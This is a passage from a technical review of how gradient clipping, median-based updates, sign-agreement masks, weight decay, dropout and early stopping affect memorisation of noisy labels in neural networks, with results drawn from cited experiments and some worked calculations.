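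The corrected gap grew more slowly as $c$ increased. For $c$ above 1, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels, which is 77.5% at 25% noise, so there was no sign that the network memorised the wrong labels. With clean labels there was little overfitting to reduce, since MNIST is easy. Zielinski and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a deeper image classifier, ResNet-32, and found that clipping reduced overfitting even with the true labels.

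Chatterjee attributed the late drop in training and test accuracy under heavy clipping partly to steps that no longer lower the average loss. For example, if three examples have gradients of 1, 1 and −5 for a parameter, the median is 1 but the average is −1, so a step based on the median raises the average loss. Chatterjee and Zielinski suggested, but did not test, that the drop might also occur because strongly supported directions reinforce themselves too much once nothing competes with them.

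### The median of three micro-batches

Clipping requires storing every per-example gradient, which is impractical for a dataset the size of ImageNet. It also does not work with batch normalisation, a common network component that makes each example's output depend on the rest of its batch. Zielinski and colleagues instead used a method they call M3, which splits each batch into three micro-batches, averages the gradients within each, and updates each parameter with the median of its three averages. Each example is in only one micro-batch, so if only one example has a nonzero gradient for a parameter, the other two averages are zero and so is the median. RM3, a version that needs less computation, uses the median of the current batch gradient and the previous two.

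They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with 0%, 50% or 100% of the labels randomised. RM3 gave a smaller gap than ordinary training in all three cases. With half the labels randomised, ordinary training fitted both the correct and the wrong labels, while RM3 fitted mainly the correct ones. To check that the median was responsible, they trained with a rolling average of three batches instead, which behaved almost exactly like ordinary training.

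Chatterjee and Zielinski later ran M3 on a larger network, ResNet-50, and replaced images with random pixels instead of changing labels. Each micro-batch had 256 images, and the control used the same settings but averaged the three micro-batches. The test accuracies below are calculated from the reported gaps and approximate training accuracies.

| Training images | Rule | Training accuracy | Gap (points) | Implied test accuracy |
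|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Average | about 100% | 47.15 | about 52.9% |
| Real | Median | almost 100% | 43.34 | at most 56.7% |
| Half replaced by noise | Average | about 100% | 77.13 | about 22.9% |
| Half replaced by noise | Median | below 50% | 25.90 | below 24.1% |
| All noise | Average | almost 100% | – | – |
| All noise | Median | about 0% | – | – |

With half the images replaced with noise, the median network learned the real images well but did not learn the noise. This is good evidence that the discarded directions were responsible for the memorisation, but much weaker evidence that discarding them helps on new images. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank by 51 points, almost entirely because training accuracy fell. Test accuracy rose by about one point at most. Memorising the noise images had apparently done little harm, as with the wrong labels in the six-feature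 data with 1,000 examples.

On real images, the gap shrank by only 3.81 points. Most of this probably came from higher test accuracy, since the median network almost reached full training accuracy. The gain is small, and the method needs careful tuning. Some learning rates made training unstable, and in the earlier experiments Zielinski and colleagues had to switch off momentum, a standard way of speeding up training, because the usual setting caused similar problems.

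### How much support a direction needs

These rules measure support within a batch, which is a much stricter test than measuring it across the whole training set. The following shares are newly calculated for the simplest case, in which every image containing a feature gives the same gradient on a parameter and every other image gives zero.

| Rule | Images that share the feature | Share of the usual push that survives |
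|---|---|---|
| Clipping, $c = 1$, MNIST | 60 of 60,000 | 9% |
| Clipping, $c = 8$, MNIST | 3,000 of 60,000 | 12% |
| M3, micro-batches of 256, ImageNet | 100 of 1.28 million | 6% |
| M3, micro-batches of 256, ImageNet | 1,000 of 1.28 million | 44% |

The strongest MNIST setting removes most of the gradient contribution of a feature that appears in half the images of one digit, even though many images share it. The experiments therefore suppress much more than directions that depend on a single example, and part of the lost training accuracy may come from useful but uncommon features.

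The calculation changes if the other examples also push on the parameter in varying directions, because the three micro-batch averages are then noisy. A small extra push from one example changes the median only when its micro-batch is the middle one, which is a third of the time. On average the median therefore moves by a third of the push, as the mean would. M3 limits a single example's influence only where its push is large compared with this noise. That becomes more likely late in training, when most examples are fitted and their gradients are small, and it may be why M3 slowed training on real images only after the network had learned about half of them.

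The choice of coordinates matters even more. The standard robust way to combine several averages is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them, which doesn't depend on coordinates. Zielinski and colleagues considered it but took the median of each parameter separately because the geometric median takes much more computation. Suppose the three averages share a common part and each also has an individual part, with the individual parts equally long and at right angles. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle whose geometric median is its centre, the ordinary average, so the geometric median suppresses the individual parts no more than averaging does. The median per parameter removes them completely if they affect different parameters. The success of M3 thus depends partly on how networks store memorised examples in individual weights, which the theory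 doesn't cover.

### Masks based on agreement in sign

An independent group reached a similar method from a different starting point. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, wanted networks to learn patterns that hold in every environment, meaning every setting in which someone collected the data. They argue that averaging gradients works like a logical OR, because a pattern found in any one environment contributes to the step. Their AND-mask keeps the average gradient for a parameter only if enough environments agree on its sign:

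$$\text{keep parameter } j \text{ if } \Big|\sum_{e=1}^{d} \mathrm{sign}(g_{e,j})\Big| \ge \tau d, \quad \text{otherwise set its gradient to } 0.$$

Here $d$ is the number of environments, $g_{e,j}$ is the gradient from environment $e$, and $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With 80 environments and $\tau = 0.2$, for example, one sign must outnumber the other by at least 16.

For CIFAR-10, Parascandolo and colleagues treated each image as its own environment and used batches of 80. With random labels, ordinary training memorised the data, but raising the mask's threshold even slightly quickly prevented this. With the true labels, the network learned and generalised both with and without the mask. When 25% of the labels were randomised, the test accuracy of ordinary training peaked early and then fell as the network memorised wrong labels. With the mask, test accuracy rose slowly but steadily,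 and the network mostly predicted the correct classes for the mislabelled images. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than the noise-image experiment, because memorisation did harm test accuracy in this case.

Unlike clipping and medians, the mask cannot raise the average loss if the step is small enough, because it either keeps each component of the average gradient or sets it to zero. The failure to memorise random labels therefore cannot be due to steps that raise the average loss. However, the mask ignores the size of each example's gradient. If most examples have small gradients of one sign for a parameter and one example has a large gradient of the opposite sign, the mask keeps the average, which that one example may dominate.

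Requiring strict agreement can also stop training, in what *SAND-mask* (2021) calls "deadzones". The paper proposes also weighting each gradient component by how well the environments agree on its magnitude. Parascandolo and colleagues thought the AND-mask unlikely to be practical for every application, but it did well in one of their tests. They trained a network to imitate a skilled player of CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, and tuned the mask and ordinary Adam over 1,024 trials each. The ten best runs with the mask had lower loss on new levels than the ten best with Adam.

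### A signal-to-noise rule for Adam

The most recent method comes from the theory of signal and noise by Litman and Guo. It updates parameter $k$ only if

$$\mu_k^2 > \frac{\sigma_k^2}{b-1},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of the per-example gradients on that parameter in a batch of $b$ examples. The coherence for a single parameter is $\alpha_k = \mu_k^2/(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2)$, and rearranging the condition gives $\alpha_k > 1/b$. The rule therefore blocks a parameter unless an average example helps at least one other example through it, to some extent. If only one example in the batch has a gradient on the parameter, $\alpha_k$ is exactly $1/b$ and the parameter does not move. If two examples have the same gradient and the rest have none, $\alpha_k$ is $2/b$ and it does. This cut-off is far more lenient than clipping eight examples at each end.

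The rule is unreliable for very small samples. In the six-feature data with one wrong label, the four pushes on the shared feature start at 1, 1, 1 and −1, which gives $\alpha_k = 1/4$. This is not above the threshold, so the model learns nothing, although the median solved this case perfectly. But with 1,000 examples and 10% wrong labels, applying the rule to the full dataset blocks all the individual features, and training stops with a shared weight of 0.78, close to the best value of 0.80.

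In practice, Litman and Guo avoid per-example gradients by tracking how much the batch gradient fluctuates over time. They multiply each Adam step by a factor $q$ between 0 and 1, which is 0 when the squared running mean of the gradient falls below a multiple of its running variance:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, q_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w_t.$$

Applying the factor after Adam's division is important because Adam would cancel a constant factor applied to the gradient before it. Parascandolo and colleagues chose a mask partly for this reason, since zeros remain zero after the division.

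Litman and Guo compared the rule with AdamW on several tasks. In one, a small network built like a language model learned division modulo 97 from a quarter of all the problems. Networks trained on this task often show grokking: they fit the training problems long before they can solve new ones. In another, a network solved a physics equation from noisy starting data. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on pairs of answers, one marked preferred and the other rejected, with the marks swapped in 30% of the pairs.

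| Task and measure | AdamW | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Division: steps to 95% accuracy on new problems | 29,450 | 5,950 |
| Physics: iterations to a relative error of 0.40 | 3,300 | 1,400 |
| Physics: lowest relative error | 0.309 | 0.249 |
| Preferences: final accuracy on clean held-out pairs | 0.566 | 0.641 |
| Preferences: average drift from the original model | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The physics comparison used the best of four learning rates for AdamW. The preference-data comparison used the same settings for both methods, so better tuning of AdamW might narrow the difference. Part of the rule's advantage on the physics task depended on a warm-up phase. Without it, the rule needed 2,500 iterations.

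Two further experiments concern early stopping. In the first, a network learned to reproduce an image from noisy pixels. With AdamW, the image was best partway through training and then got worse as the network fitted the noise. With the rule, the image kept improving, so there was no need to pick a stopping point. In the second, a network learned to predict a chaotic system from noisy measurements. The rule's final error was lower than AdamW's at its best checkpoint, so even perfectly timed early stopping would not have matched it. This suggests that holding back some directions can do more than halting all of them.

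### Selective damping or slower fitting

The experiments rule out the possibility that these methods memorise less in a fixed number of steps only because they slow all learning. On ImageNet, M3 almost completely fitted the real images but learned nothing from pure noise in the same number of passes. Litman and Guo's rule sped up learning on the division task, and on the preference data it reached a lasting accuracy of 0.56 in 100 steps, while AdamW took 338.

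It is harder to rule out that the methods mostly stop the network from learning what it would have learned last. Zielinski and colleagues counted how many of eight networks misclassified each ImageNet training image once the networks had learned half the data. Training with RM3 on the true labels then fitted 99% of the images that all eight networks had classified correctly at that point, but only 61% of those that all eight had misclassified. This last group makes up a third of ImageNet but about four fifths of the images that RM3 failed to fit. Ordinary training fitted all of them.

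The Coherent Gradients hypothesis predicts this if hard images depend more on weakly supported directions. But ordinary training stopped at the same training accuracy, about 84%, would also have missed mainly the images it learns late, which Ravikumar and colleagues observed tend to be highly memorised. Zielinski and colleagues did not report a comparison with ordinary training stopped at that accuracy, which would show whether the median specifically suppresses weakly supported directions or has much the same effect as stopping early.

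### Whether standard regularisers do the same

None of these experiments measures what weight decay, dropout or early stopping does to weakly supported directions, and a similar outcome does not establish a similar mechanism. Well-tuned dropout also hindered the fitting of noise in experiments by Arpit and colleagues, but in linear models it penalizes rare features only lightly, which is the opposite of what clipping does. Chatterjee described clipping as "a different way to limit the impact of weak gradients" from early stopping and called a comparison of the two interesting, but did not run one.

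Parascandolo and colleagues compared their mask with standard regularisers on an artificial task. Each input contained a pair of interleaved spirals, which determined the label in every environment but were hard to learn. It also contained a simple shortcut that differed between environments. In the test data, the spirals were the same but the shortcuts were random. Networks with dropout, an L1 penalty or an L2 penalty did not solve the task, and only the mask led to perfect test accuracy.

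This counts against a broad version of the damping claim, in which standard regularisers suppress any direction that lacks wide agreement. It is weaker evidence against the version about single examples, because many examples within an environment shared each shortcut. A network that used the shortcuts would have had no generalisation gap on new data from the training environments.

The most reliable results came from combining the mask with an L1 or L2 penalty. Parascandolo and colleagues explain that some units respond to the shortcuts from the start because of their random initial weights. A mask can stop these weights from growing but cannot remove them, whereas a penalty shrinks them. Litman and Guo's rule likewise does not apply the factor $q$ to weight decay, so a parameter that the rule blocks still decays towards zero. Together, the rule and weight decay act like the "background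 force" that Chatterjee and Zielinski attributed to weight decay alone, because the rule supplies the threshold that weight decay lacks.

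## Experiments that vary weight decay, dropout and early stopping

Clipping and masking are designed to suppress weakly supported gradient directions. To test whether weight decay, dropout and early stopping also suppress them, researchers usually replace some or all of the training labels with random ones and measure how well a network trained with the regulariser fits them. A network has to fit random labels entirely, or almost entirely, by memorising them. If a regulariser works by damping weakly supported directions, it should therefore lower training accuracy much more on random labels than on true ones.

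### Random labels with the regularisers on

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet with Inception v3, a large image classifier.

| Regulariser | Training accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.53% | 95.20% |
| Weight decay | 90.60% | 87.81% |
| Weight decay and dropout | – | 91.18% |

Weight decay lowered training accuracy by 8.93 points with true labels and 7.39 with random ones, so it held back the learning of real categories at least as much as the memorising of noise. The results favour the damping claim more when a prediction counts as right if the label is among the network's five best guesses. On that measure, weight decay did not reduce accuracy with true labels but reduced it by about 3 points with random ones. Adding dropout to weight decay made the network fit random labels better, which is the opposite of what we would expect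 if the damping claim were true. However, Zhang and colleagues reported only one figure for each condition and did not tune the settings for random labels.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a small Inception network and fully connected networks still fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay on, but a small AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on them. Five pairs of networks trained on the true labels differed only in weight decay, and all reached 100% training accuracy. Within these pairs, weight decay changed test accuracy by between −0.26 and +1.29 percentage points. They concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for a small gap between training and test accuracy.

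Arpit and colleagues replied in 2017 with a wider comparison. They trained small AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, some with true labels and some with random ones. They varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, weight decay from 0 to 1, and the strength of several forms of added noise. For each regulariser, they plotted the best validation accuracy on real data against the final training accuracy on random labels. A flat curve means that the regulariser can limit memorisation without hurting performance on real data. Dropout did best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds images altered to mislead the network. Arpit and colleagues concluded that regularisers control the speed of memorisation, which is a weaker claim than saying they prevent it.

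A regulariser that slows all learning equally could also produce a flat curve, because noise takes longer to fit. The experiment used separate training sets for the true and random labels, so it could not show which labels a network fits first when it trains on both together.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) measured memorisation during ordinary training by giving each training image a random label as well as its true one. An extra layer learned to predict the random label from the network's final features, without passing any gradient back to the rest of the network. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this layer eventually got about 70% of the random labels right. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-100, dropout and weight decay each lowered the layer's accuracy on the random labels.

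That is evidence that both methods make individual images harder to tell apart, but it does not explain why they help on new images. Becker and colleagues also directly penalized features from which the extra layer could predict random labels, which reduced the layer's accuracy to chance. With this penalty, test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% while training accuracy fell, but on CIFAR-100 test accuracy got worse and training accuracy stayed the same.

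The form of the penalty matters too. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) compares ordinary weight decay with a penalty on the nuclear norm of each weight matrix, the sum of its singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches its main directions). This is an L1 penalty on the singular values, so it does not weaken as they shrink. On MNIST, with between 10% and 60% of the labels randomised, the nuclear norm penalty's advantage over ordinary weight decay grew with the noise and reached 17.78 percentage points. Networks trained with it also memorised fewer wrong labels. Similarly, in the linear calculations, an L1 penalty removed the individual features, while an L2 penalty only shrank them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise finds that several kinds of network can still reach a low training loss under strong ordinary weight decay.

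### When weight decay matters

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) found in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* that weight decay matters most early in training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and switched weight decay on or off partway through. Switching it off after about 100 epochs did no measurable harm. The test error was about 5% with weight decay throughout, but about 7% when weight decay started only at epoch 50. This is evidence against the idea that weight decay works by holding back late memorisation, since it should then matter most towards the end of training.

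The networks whose weight decay was removed partway through training all ended with a training loss close to zero, so early weight decay did not prevent them from memorising the difficult images along with the easy ones. Those that kept weight decay for the first 100 epochs still generalised as well as networks that kept it throughout.

Golatkar and colleagues also applied weight decay for only 50 epochs at a time. The last column below is a new calculation from their learning-rate schedule.

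| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in test accuracy | Share of the shrinkage in a full run |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1.92 points | 78% |
| 25–75 | 1.39 points | 37% |
| 50–100 | 0.24 points | 17% |

Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step. The learning rate $\eta$ fell by 3% per epoch, so the shrinkage per step fell too, even when $\lambda$ was constant. The second half of training accounts for less than 5% of the total shrinkage. Switching weight decay off at epoch 100 therefore removed very little of it, which makes the result less surprising.

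The learning-rate schedule does not explain the whole effect, however, because moving the window from epochs 25–75 to epochs 50–100 roughly halves the shrinkage but removes more than four fifths of the gain. A constant learning rate would better separate timing from strength, but when Golatkar and colleagues tried one, the networks trained too poorly for the results to be conclusive.

A defender of the damping claim could answer that early damping matters most because early differences have the longest time to grow, as the expansion factor in Chatterjee and Zielinski's theorem implies. These results are consistent with that answer. They fit less well with the idea that weight decay helps by limiting the influence of the last few unfitted examples, since weight decay had little effect by that stage of training.

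### The effective learning rate

A rival account explains the benefit of weight decay without referring to individual examples. It is based on normalisation, which most image classifiers use. Batch normalisation rescales the inputs to each unit to a standard mean and spread, so multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number leaves the network's output unchanged. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed that an L2 penalty on such a layer cannot make the learned function simpler, because the network can shrink the weights without changing the function.

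The size of the weights still affects training. If the weights of a normalised layer double, the loss stays the same but the gradient halves. A step half as long turns a weight vector twice as long by only a quarter of the angle. Only the direction of the vector affects the output, so the rate that counts is the effective learning rate,

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}.$$

Without weight decay, gradient steps keep lengthening the weight vector and the effective learning rate falls towards zero. Weight decay eventually balances this growth, which keeps the steps large. In van Laarhoven's simple model of this balance, $\|w\|^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, so the effective rate is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. (The paper gives $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$ for the effective rate too, but $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$ follows from its own formulas and matches its finding that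 the best learning rate is inversely proportional to $\lambda$.)

In experiments on CIFAR-10, van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step. The strength of weight decay then had almost no effect on test error, except at very high values.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested the account more directly. Weight decay raised the test accuracy of a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 from 73.61% to 77.73%. They then trained the same network without weight decay but, after each epoch, rescaled the weights of each normalised layer to the length they had at the same epoch of the run with weight decay. This rescaling changes the effective learning rate but not the network's predictions, and it recovered almost all of the gain in accuracy. Adding weight decay to the last layer, which is not normalised, recovered the rest.

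This is strong evidence against direct damping in normalised layers. Weight decay and the rescaling both multiply every weight in a layer by the same factor, so neither can directly shrink the memorised part of the weights relative to the shared part. Any selective effect would have to come from the larger steps that follow.

The account is less complete for networks without normalisation. On CIFAR-10, weight decay raised the test accuracy of the same kind of residual network by 4.52 points with batch normalisation and by 1.16 points without it. The 1.16-point gain needs another explanation, because the size of the weights affects the output of a network without batch normalisation.

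Golatkar and colleagues raised a different objection to the effective-learning-rate account. Networks with weight decay in epochs 50–100 had a higher effective learning rate for most of training than those with weight decay in epochs 0–50, but weight decay improved their test accuracy much less. The timing results were also similar without batch normalisation. They concluded that a high effective rate helps only early in training. Across their runs, test accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the average effective rate over the first 100 epochs and 0.85 with the average over the last 100. These results refine the effective-learning-rate account more than they refute it, and they offer no particular support for damping.

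D’Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, extended the explanation to networks without normalisation. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further simply by enlarging its weights. Weight decay prevents this, so the loss stays above zero and the gradients keep varying from batch to batch. They conjecture that, at a high learning rate, this noise makes training behave on average as if it were minimising

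$$L_\lambda(w) + \eta\,\sigma^2\,\|J(w)\|^2.$$

Here $L_\lambda$ is the training loss with its L2 penalty, $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, and $\|J(w)\|^2$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, averaged over the training examples. In their experiments with ResNet-18, settings with the same product $\eta\lambda$ had similar test errors, and $\|J\|$ was smaller when the product was higher.

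The extra penalty counts each example's response whether or not it agrees with the others, so it does not single out weakly supported directions. It could still affect them indirectly, because the mean squared length of the per-example gradients, which is the denominator of coherence, depends on the same responses. If the penalty shortened the per-example gradients more than the average gradient, coherence would rise. D'Angelo and colleagues did not test for this.

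### Grokking

Grokking is better evidence that weight decay removes memorised solutions, because the network has already fitted its training data when test accuracy rises. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) varies depth, architecture, activation function and regularisation, and finds that weight decay has the most influence on whether and when grokking occurs. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives figures for arithmetic modulo 97, with ten networks at each weight decay strength.

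| Weight decay | Networks that grokked | Average time to grok, relative to $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 20 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, explains how weight decay could cause this. Musat proved that, when the learning rate and penalty are very small, a network that has memorised its data moves in whichever direction shrinks its weights fastest while staying close to zero training loss. In the simplest example, a model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ learns to add from the single sum $1+1=2$. Starting from the weights $(-1, 1)$, gradient descent quickly reaches about $(0, 2)$, which fits that sum but gets most others wrong. Weight decay then moves the weights slowly along the line $w_1+w_2=2$ to about $(1,1)$, which adds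 any two numbers correctly.

The same thing happens on the "real" six-feature data if training starts from a memorised solution. Give each of the four individual features a weight $a = 1$ and the shared feature a weight $s = 0$. This fits all four training examples, so gradient descent without weight decay never moves, and the held-out prediction stays at 0. With a small penalty, and with $t$ equal to the learning rate times the number of steps, the weights follow

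$$a \approx 0.2 + 0.8\,e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad s \approx 0.8\,\big(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\big).$$

The held-out prediction rises from 0 to about 0.8 while the training loss stays close to zero. At a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.01$, the change is half complete after about 690 steps. Weight decay left the ratio between shared and individual weights unchanged when training started from zero, but here it moves weight from the individual features to the shared one, as the damping claim predicts.

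But no training example supports the direction of this movement, so it is not weakly supported in the sense of the claim. The movement lowers the individual weights and raises the shared weight by the same amount, which changes no training prediction, so every per-example gradient is at right angles to it. Weight decay is removing something that was there from the start. If even one example supports a direction, a small penalty barely affects it in the end. In the version with one wrong label, a penalty of 0.001 leaves more than 99% of the memorised part in place.

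*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) identifies the same mechanism in linear models more generally. In these models, only weight decay changes the components that don't affect the training predictions, and its strength determines how long generalisation is delayed. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026), delayed generalisation likewise requires the network to stay near a good fit until unnecessary variation in its predictions dies away.

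Weight decay can also align the input weights of hidden units. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units on four points, starting from large weights. The network fitted the points within about 450 epochs. Over tens of thousands of further epochs, the units' input weights lined up along a few directions, and the test loss fell late in training. Zhang and Xu had found a similar alignment under dropout.

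Grokking can occur without weight decay. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a two-layer network without weight decay on 80% of all possible modular addition sums, and it reached perfect test accuracy. They argue that networks generalise by learning the symmetries of the task, such as $x+y=y+x$, and that weight decay mainly simplifies the representation afterwards. Training on 80% of the sums makes the task easier than in many grokking experiments, so weight decay may still matter in other cases.

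Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved that test accuracy can rise late without any weight decay, using a model simple enough to solve. Each input has a core feature, equal to the label times a small number $\varepsilon$, and many noise features unrelated to the label. The weight on the core feature is a product of two learned numbers. The model first fits most of the training labels through the noise features, then slowly shifts to the core feature. This shift can raise test accuracy late in training when there are more examples than noise features.

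In this model weight decay can also do the opposite of what the damping claim says. Training ends with the core feature accounting for a share

$$\theta_* = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right)$$

of each label, where $q$ is the share of the variation in the labels that the noise features cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, $q$ is about 0.1. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a penalty of only 0.001 makes $\theta_*$ zero, and the model does no better than chance on new data. The core feature is present in every example and always has the right sign, so no direction has wider support. Weight decay removes it anyway because it is small, while the model goes on using the noise features.

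Networks can also generalise while retaining what they have memorised. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. They split the weights of each hidden unit into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest. Even at 80% noise, this reduced network had near-perfect test accuracy, although the full network's answers were badly corrupted. The discarded part mostly reproduced the wrong labels, so the full network still retained the memorised noise after 200,000 epochs of training with weight decay.

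Liu and Lu found that stronger weight decay limited memorisation in these experiments. Networks had to be larger to fit all the wrong labels, as if weight decay had made every network smaller. They suggest that the rule and the noise then compete more for the remaining capacity. This limit was less necessary for large networks, because their test accuracy generally improved with size even after they had fitted every wrong label.

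### Early stopping and the order of learning

Early stopping can prevent memorisation only if the network learns useful patterns first. Much of the older evidence indicates that it does. When Arpit and colleagues corrupted between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted the wrong labels, then declined. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping Is Provably Robust to Label Noise for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2020) proves a version of this for clustered data. Close to its starting point, gradient descent fits the correct labels and essentially ignores the wrong ones. To fit the wrong labels, it must move much further, which takes many more steps.

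This agrees well with the damping claim. In a cluster with mostly correct labels, the gradients from the correct labels outweigh those from the wrong ones, so the network can fit the wrong labels only through the remaining, weaker directions.

With true labels, the benefit of early stopping varies. Zhang and colleagues saw no potential benefit on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, their network without regularisers peaked at 63.16% test accuracy and ended at 59.80%. With weight decay, it peaked at 72.57% and ended at 67.18%. Weight decay improved both figures, but it also increased the potential gain from early stopping from 3.36 points to 5.39. If both methods worked mainly by suppressing the same late memorisation, weight decay should have reduced that gain.

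Networks do not always learn clean labels first. In Liu and Lu's experiments, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with several optimisers, and a similar order appeared on MNIST with a three-layer network. All of these runs used full batches. Liu and Lu suggest that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a correct one early in training, so a mislabelled example can improve faster even though fewer other examples support it. The differences in speed were modest, but they show that the order of learning depends on more than agreement between examples.

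In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained large networks on data with label noise and found that test error could fall, rise and then fall again as training continued, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. A user who stops at the first sustained rise misses the second fall. The second fall comes after the network has begun to fit the wrong labels, so more training can improve predictions without undoing the memorisation.

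A small calculation shows how this can happen when a model learns three independent directions at different speeds. Suppose that a useful direction learns at rate 1, a direction that contains only noise at rate 0.01, and another useful direction at rate 0.0001. With suitable sizes for the three parts, the test loss is

$$e^{-2t} + 0.3\,\big(1-e^{-0.01t}\big)^2 + 0.5\,e^{-0.0002t}.$$

It falls from 1.5 to 0.50 by $t = 5$, rises to 0.75 at around $t = 420$ and eventually falls to 0.30. Stopping at the first minimum avoids the noise but misses the slow useful direction, which matters more. This does not establish what causes double descent in deep networks.

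Two theoretical papers from 2025 describe conditions in which the order is favourable. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that networks that generate images by gradually removing noise begin to produce good images before they begin to reproduce their training images. The training time needed to produce good images hardly depends on the number of training images, while the time at which reproduction begins grows in proportion to that number. More data therefore leaves a longer period in which to stop training.

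Simple averaging predicts the same scaling, because a feature found in only one of $m$ examples receives $1/m$ of that example's push, while a feature common to all of them receives the full push. Bonnaire and colleagues instead derived their result from a simplified model with random features. The result does not depend on the damping claim, but it is among the closest quantitative matches to the idea that early stopping works because individual examples are slow to have an effect.

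Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, found a similar separation in supervised learning. A wide network trained on many examples per input dimension learns useful features quickly and overfits much more slowly. If training continues for long enough, the network can also lose some of those features. Early stopping would prevent both the overfitting and the loss of features, so its benefit alone doesn't measure how much memorisation it avoided.

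### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

Most of these experiments train networks for the same number of epochs with and without a regulariser, so lower accuracy on random labels may only mean that the regularised network is further behind in training. A fair comparison would use networks at the same training loss, measured without the L2 penalty and with dropout switched off.

Comparing networks at equal loss is not enough if the training set contains wrong labels, because the networks may have fitted different numbers of those labels. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. A network with 80% training accuracy may have fitted all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones, or four fifths of each. The experimenter should therefore know which labels are wrong and record accuracy on the correct and wrong labels separately throughout training. If a regulariser only slows learning, plotting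 one accuracy against the other should give the same curve with and without it. If it selectively damps memorisation, the network should fit fewer wrong labels at any given accuracy on the correct ones.

The runs being compared also need the same starting weights and effective learning rate. On the six-feature data, weight decay had no selective effect when training started from zero, but a large one when it started from a memorised solution. For normalised layers, the rescaling that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used can give an unregularised network the same step sizes as one with weight decay. Even then, other differences in the training path can affect the result. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered all the rates to the same value halfway through. The networks ended with the same training loss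 and weight norm but different test errors.

Such a comparison needs no separate run for early stopping, because each point on the unregularised curve represents a network whose training was stopped early. To show that weight decay or dropout does more than early stopping, an experiment would have to find that it gives better results than that curve.

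## Measurements of gradient agreement during training

Researchers have to measure gradients to find out how many examples supported each training step, because accuracy curves only show which examples the network has fitted. Several groups have made these measurements, mostly to understand gradient descent rather than to compare regularisers.

### Coherence on real images and on noise

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure coherence, $\alpha$, by keeping a running total of the gradients and another of their squared lengths, so they don't have to store the gradients of individual examples in memory. They report $m\alpha$, the number of examples that an average example helps, for a sample of $m = 50{,}000$ images.

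Batch normalisation complicates the measurement, because an example whose output depends on the rest of its batch has no gradient of its own. In earlier work, Chatterjee and Zielinski normalised with running averages instead, as a finished network does. These averages lagged behind when the loss changed quickly, which inflated the coherence. The method also ignored each example's effect on the losses of the others in its batch, so the gradients it measured differed from those that updated the weights. They later measured the coherence of whole batches of $k$ examples, $\alpha_{\text{batch}}$, and calculated the per-example value from it:

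$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{batch}}}{k - (k-1)\,\alpha_{\text{batch}}}.$$

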